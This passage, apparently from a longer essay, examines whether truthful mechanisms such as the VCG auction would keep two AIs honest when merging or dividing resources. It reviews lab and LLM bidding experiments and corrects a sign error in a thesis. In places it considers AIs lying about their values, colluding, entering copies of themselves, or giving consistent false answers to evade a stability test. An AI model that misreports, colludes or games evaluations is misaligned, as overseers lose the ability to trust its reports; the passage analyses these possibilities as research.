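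*Flip a coin or vote* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2016) tested the expected-externality mechanism and whether subjects wanted to use it. The 150 subjects, mostly students in Mannheim, decided in groups of three whether to carry out a project. Each subject's value for the project was equally likely to be any of four amounts. In each of 18 rounds, subjects chose between two of four rules: the expected-externality mechanism, a majority vote, a coin toss, and no project at all. The computer then applied the choice of one randomly selected group member, so nobody had a reason to misstate which rule they preferred.

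The table shows, in euros, how much the project should have been worth to a group on average and how much it was worth given how subjects actually reported and voted in the first 12 rounds.

| Possible values | Expected externality, in theory | Expected externality, achieved | Majority vote, in theory | Majority vote, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
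| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

False reports reduced the value of the expected-externality mechanism by 12% to 32%. Majority voting lost less in every case and outperformed the mechanism in the first, where its theoretical disadvantage was small. Hoffmann and Renes suspect that the losses had a more systematic cause than a few confused subjects.

The incentive to be honest was weak. In the first version of the game, a subject with value 1 who claimed 3 raised the chance that the project went ahead by 3/16, which was worth about €0.19, but paid €0.375 more. The lie therefore cost about €0.19 on average, and only one of the 18 rounds counted for payment. Two AIs dividing a galaxy would have much more at stake, so the losses in the laboratory are a poor guide to what the AIs would lose by lying.

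The subjects' choices between rules are more relevant to mergers. In the first 12 rounds, subjects chose a rule before they knew their own value. In the first version, 77% preferred the expected-externality mechanism to having no project, and 81% preferred it to a coin toss. Only 36% preferred it to a majority vote, which was reasonable because subjects earned more under voting in practice.

In the last six rounds, subjects learned their value before choosing a rule. Those who would gain from the project still wanted an efficient rule, but those who would lose from it chose "no project" whenever they could. But when the alternative was a coin toss, even those who would lose preferred the efficient rule, because it gave them some influence over the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem and Segal and Whinston's work on fallbacks predict this pattern. Hoffmann and Renes recommend settling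 the decision rule before an issue comes up.

### Language models as bidders

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item among three copies of a language model. The prompts gave the copies different values for the item, such as 40, 65 and 90. In that example, the copy with value 90 should win and pay 65. They ran 30 auctions with each of two open Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

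| Model | Right bidder won | Winner bid exactly its value | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to a language model's behaviour, and that whether it does depends on the model. But if the second bidder was honest, every winning bid between 75 and 100 won at the same price of 65. The smaller model lost no money by bidding inaccurately, just as A lost none by exaggerating in the earlier example. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the auction or was merely imprecise.

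The larger model's perfect record is also ambiguous. A model can bid 90 because it sees that honesty is best, or because it repeats the number from its prompt. Running the same auction with a rule that the winner pays its own bid could separate the two explanations, since a model that understood the incentives would then bid below 90. Albayaydh and Zhao ask whether the honesty is general or specific to the way they framed the auction. In their first run, a scoring error also made Llama 4 Scout appear less honest than it was, because their program read the first number in its answer as the bid instead of the last.

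The same models also bargained in pairs without a truthful rule. Each pair divided 100 units of each of two goods. The agents had different favourites, and each valued its favourite twice as much as the other good. Giving each agent all of its favourite good achieves the highest total value, and splitting everything evenly achieves 75% of that. Pairs that reached a deal averaged between 75% and 84% of the highest total, so they missed much of the gain available from their different preferences. Both models were well behind the strongest available in 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how better models would bargain.

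### Values that change with the prompt

Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that the VCG mechanism fails for language models because their preferences depend on their prompts. With two or more such agents, Guo claims, there is always some assignment of prompts under which honesty is not a dominant strategy for at least one of them.

In the proof, an agent prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $a'$ under its actual prompt, but would prefer $a'$ under a different prompt. The agent reports the values it would have had under the different prompt, and the mechanism picks $a'$. Guo calculates that the agent gains from this if the other agents prefer $a$ strongly enough. The agent would then profit by harming the others, which the Clarke tax prevents. This result comes from a sign error in the payment. The proof charges the agent the others'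 total value when the agent takes part minus their total when it doesn't. That difference is zero or negative, so the agent in effect receives the Clarke tax instead of paying it.

For example, suppose the agent values $a$ at 2 and $a'$ at 0, while the others value $a$ at 3 and $a'$ at 0. With honest reports, the mechanism picks $a$ and the agent owes nothing. If the agent lies and gets $a'$, it loses 2 in value. It should also pay 3 for the harm to the others, which leaves it 5 worse off than if it had been honest. With the sign in the thesis, it receives 3 instead and ends up 1 better off than if it had been honest.

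With the correct sign, the proof fails and the original theorem still holds. An agent with a given prompt has definite values, and reporting them honestly is best for it whatever the others report. Reporting the values it would have had under another prompt is a false report like any other, which the theorem already covers.

Prompt-dependence is a problem, however, because an agent may have no single value to report. How serious the problem is depends on whose values count.

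If a company instructs a model to bid on its behalf, the prompt is how the company reports its value. A prompt that makes the model overvalue the galaxy is equivalent to an exaggerated bid, and the VCG mechanism deters it as it deters any other.

Honest reporting is harder to define for an AI that acts for itself if its values change with the prompt. Suppose A values the galaxy at 0.8 under one prompt and 0.4 under another, and B values it at 0.6. Under the first prompt, A honestly reports 0.8, wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. By its values under the second prompt, it loses 0.2. Either report would be honest, and the efficient decision is undefined until the agents agree on which of A's values counts. If A knows that its values may change and wants to do well by whichever it ends up with, it can report their average, because its payoff is linear in its value.

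The greatest danger is that B could choose the wording. If B phrases the question so that A honestly reports 0.4, B wins the galaxy for 0.4 although it is worth 0.6 to B. The VCG proof assumes that an agent can't change what the others report, but here B can. An operator that writes the questions could also influence the reports. The agents could reduce the risk by agreeing on the wording in advance or by averaging A's reports over many wordings that neither of them chose alone.

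Guo recommends obviously truthful rules, an idea from the economist Shengwu Li. Under such a rule, whenever an agent could depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An auction with a rising price is an example. If A values the galaxy at 0.9 and the price is 0.5, dropping out gives A nothing, and staying in until the price reaches 0.9 can't leave it worse off. A sealed-bid VCG auction is not obviously truthful, because an honest report of 0.9 may give A nothing, while a false report of 0.95 gives it 0.9 if B reports zero. To see that the lie never does better, A has to compare the two for every report B might make.

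Obviously truthful rules help agents that reason poorly, but they don't give an agent a stable value. If A's value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the price is rising, the result depends on when the change happens. Guo's guarantee for these rules assumes that prompt changes shift values only a little compared with the gap between honesty and the best deviation. The VCG mechanism also tolerates small shifts. In the galaxy example, an agent whose report is off by $\delta$ loses $\delta^2/2$ on average, or 0.005 if $\delta$ is 0.1.

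Guo's own estimates also suggest that faulty reasoning is the more common failure. They cover GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B on 500 instances from a set of strategy games. The models departed from the best available strategy between 11% and 19% of the time, even when finding it required looking at most two steps ahead. The estimated chance that changing the prompt reversed a preference was only 1.5% to 3.1%. All four models are now old, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

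### Learning values from comparisons

An agent may have stable values but be unable to state them as numbers. It may only be able to say which of two outcomes it prefers, and it may sometimes get that wrong. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) shows that VCG payments still work approximately in this case.

A planner asks each agent to compare $K$ pairs of allocations, estimates the agent's costs from the answers, and applies the VCG rule to the estimates. The paper assumes that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the allocation, and that only the weights are private. It also assumes that an honest agent's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choice in which the agent prefers $a$ to $a'$ with probability

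$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(a'))}},$$

where $u$ is the agent's utility. The agent nearly always picks the better option when the difference is large, and is close to guessing when it is small.

The argument that lies gain little is a short extension of Groves's proof. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s true cost, $\hat c_i$ the planner's estimate after honest answers, and $\hat C$ the estimated total cost to the others. Apart from an amount that the agent can't affect, its payoff from allocation $a$ is

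$$-c_i(a) - \hat C(a).$$

When the agent answers honestly, the planner picks the allocation with the smallest $\hat c_i + \hat C$. If the estimated difference in the agent's cost between any two allocations is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, this allocation is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one for the agent. A lie can't do better than the best allocation, so it can gain at most $\varepsilon$.

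With high probability, the possible gain from lying, $\varepsilon$, scales as $d/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the number of questions. Halving the gain therefore takes four times as many questions, as does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles. The number of possible allocations doesn't matter, which is encouraging for a merger with many possible successors. But an advanced AI's goals may have very many features, and the agents would first have to agree on a list of them. If the list left out something that A cares about, no number of questions would reveal it.

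Landolt and colleagues also study decisions that repeat over many rounds, with the planner alternating between asking questions and making decisions. They prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows only like $T^{2/3}$, so the loss per round approaches zero. Two AIs that merge only once can't benefit from this, although they could ask each other many questions before they merge.

Random mistakes in A's answers average out only if the answers vary around a fixed set of values. If the answers depend on how each question is worded, more questions give a more precise estimate of an average over wordings, so whoever chooses the wordings determines what the planner measures.

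### Inferring the behaviour of more capable agents

Laboratory subjects lied mostly because they didn't see that honesty was best, or because lying barely lowered their payoff or didn't lower it at all. An AI able to negotiate a merger should easily follow a proof a few lines long, so the rates of 10% and 47% aren't forecasts for such agents. The experiments with Llama models have the same limitation, because they measure how well a model understands the rules and how consistently it reports its value, while the theorems concern what would be best for it.

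Better understanding also has a drawback, because an agent that can see why honesty is best in a simple auction can also see when it isn't, such as when it could enter several copies of itself or collude with another bidder. None of these experiments with language models gave the bidders those options. A model that bids its exact value in all 30 auctions may not be looking for them.

Even highly capable agents may lie when lying doesn't hurt them. If B values the galaxy at 0.6 and knows that A will report 0.9, B gets nothing from any report below 0.9. Even if B understands the rule perfectly, it has no selfish reason to choose 0.6 over any other report in that range, and a spiteful B would claim 0.89 to make A pay more. Keeping each agent uncertain about the other's report removes most cases where a lie does as well as the truth, because any lie might then change the decision to the liar's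 disadvantage.

Hoffmann and Renes's finding about participation is more likely to carry over to advanced AIs because it doesn't depend on confusion. Their subjects blocked the efficient rule when they knew they would do better without it, and a more capable agent would notice this at least as quickly.

No theorem settles whether an AI's values are stable, so the question has to be tested by experiment. A tester could ask the AI about the same outcomes in many wordings and languages and check whether its reports agree. Disagreement would show that the AI has no single value for the mechanism to use. Agreement would be weaker evidence of stable values, because a capable AI that recognised the test could give the same false answer every time.
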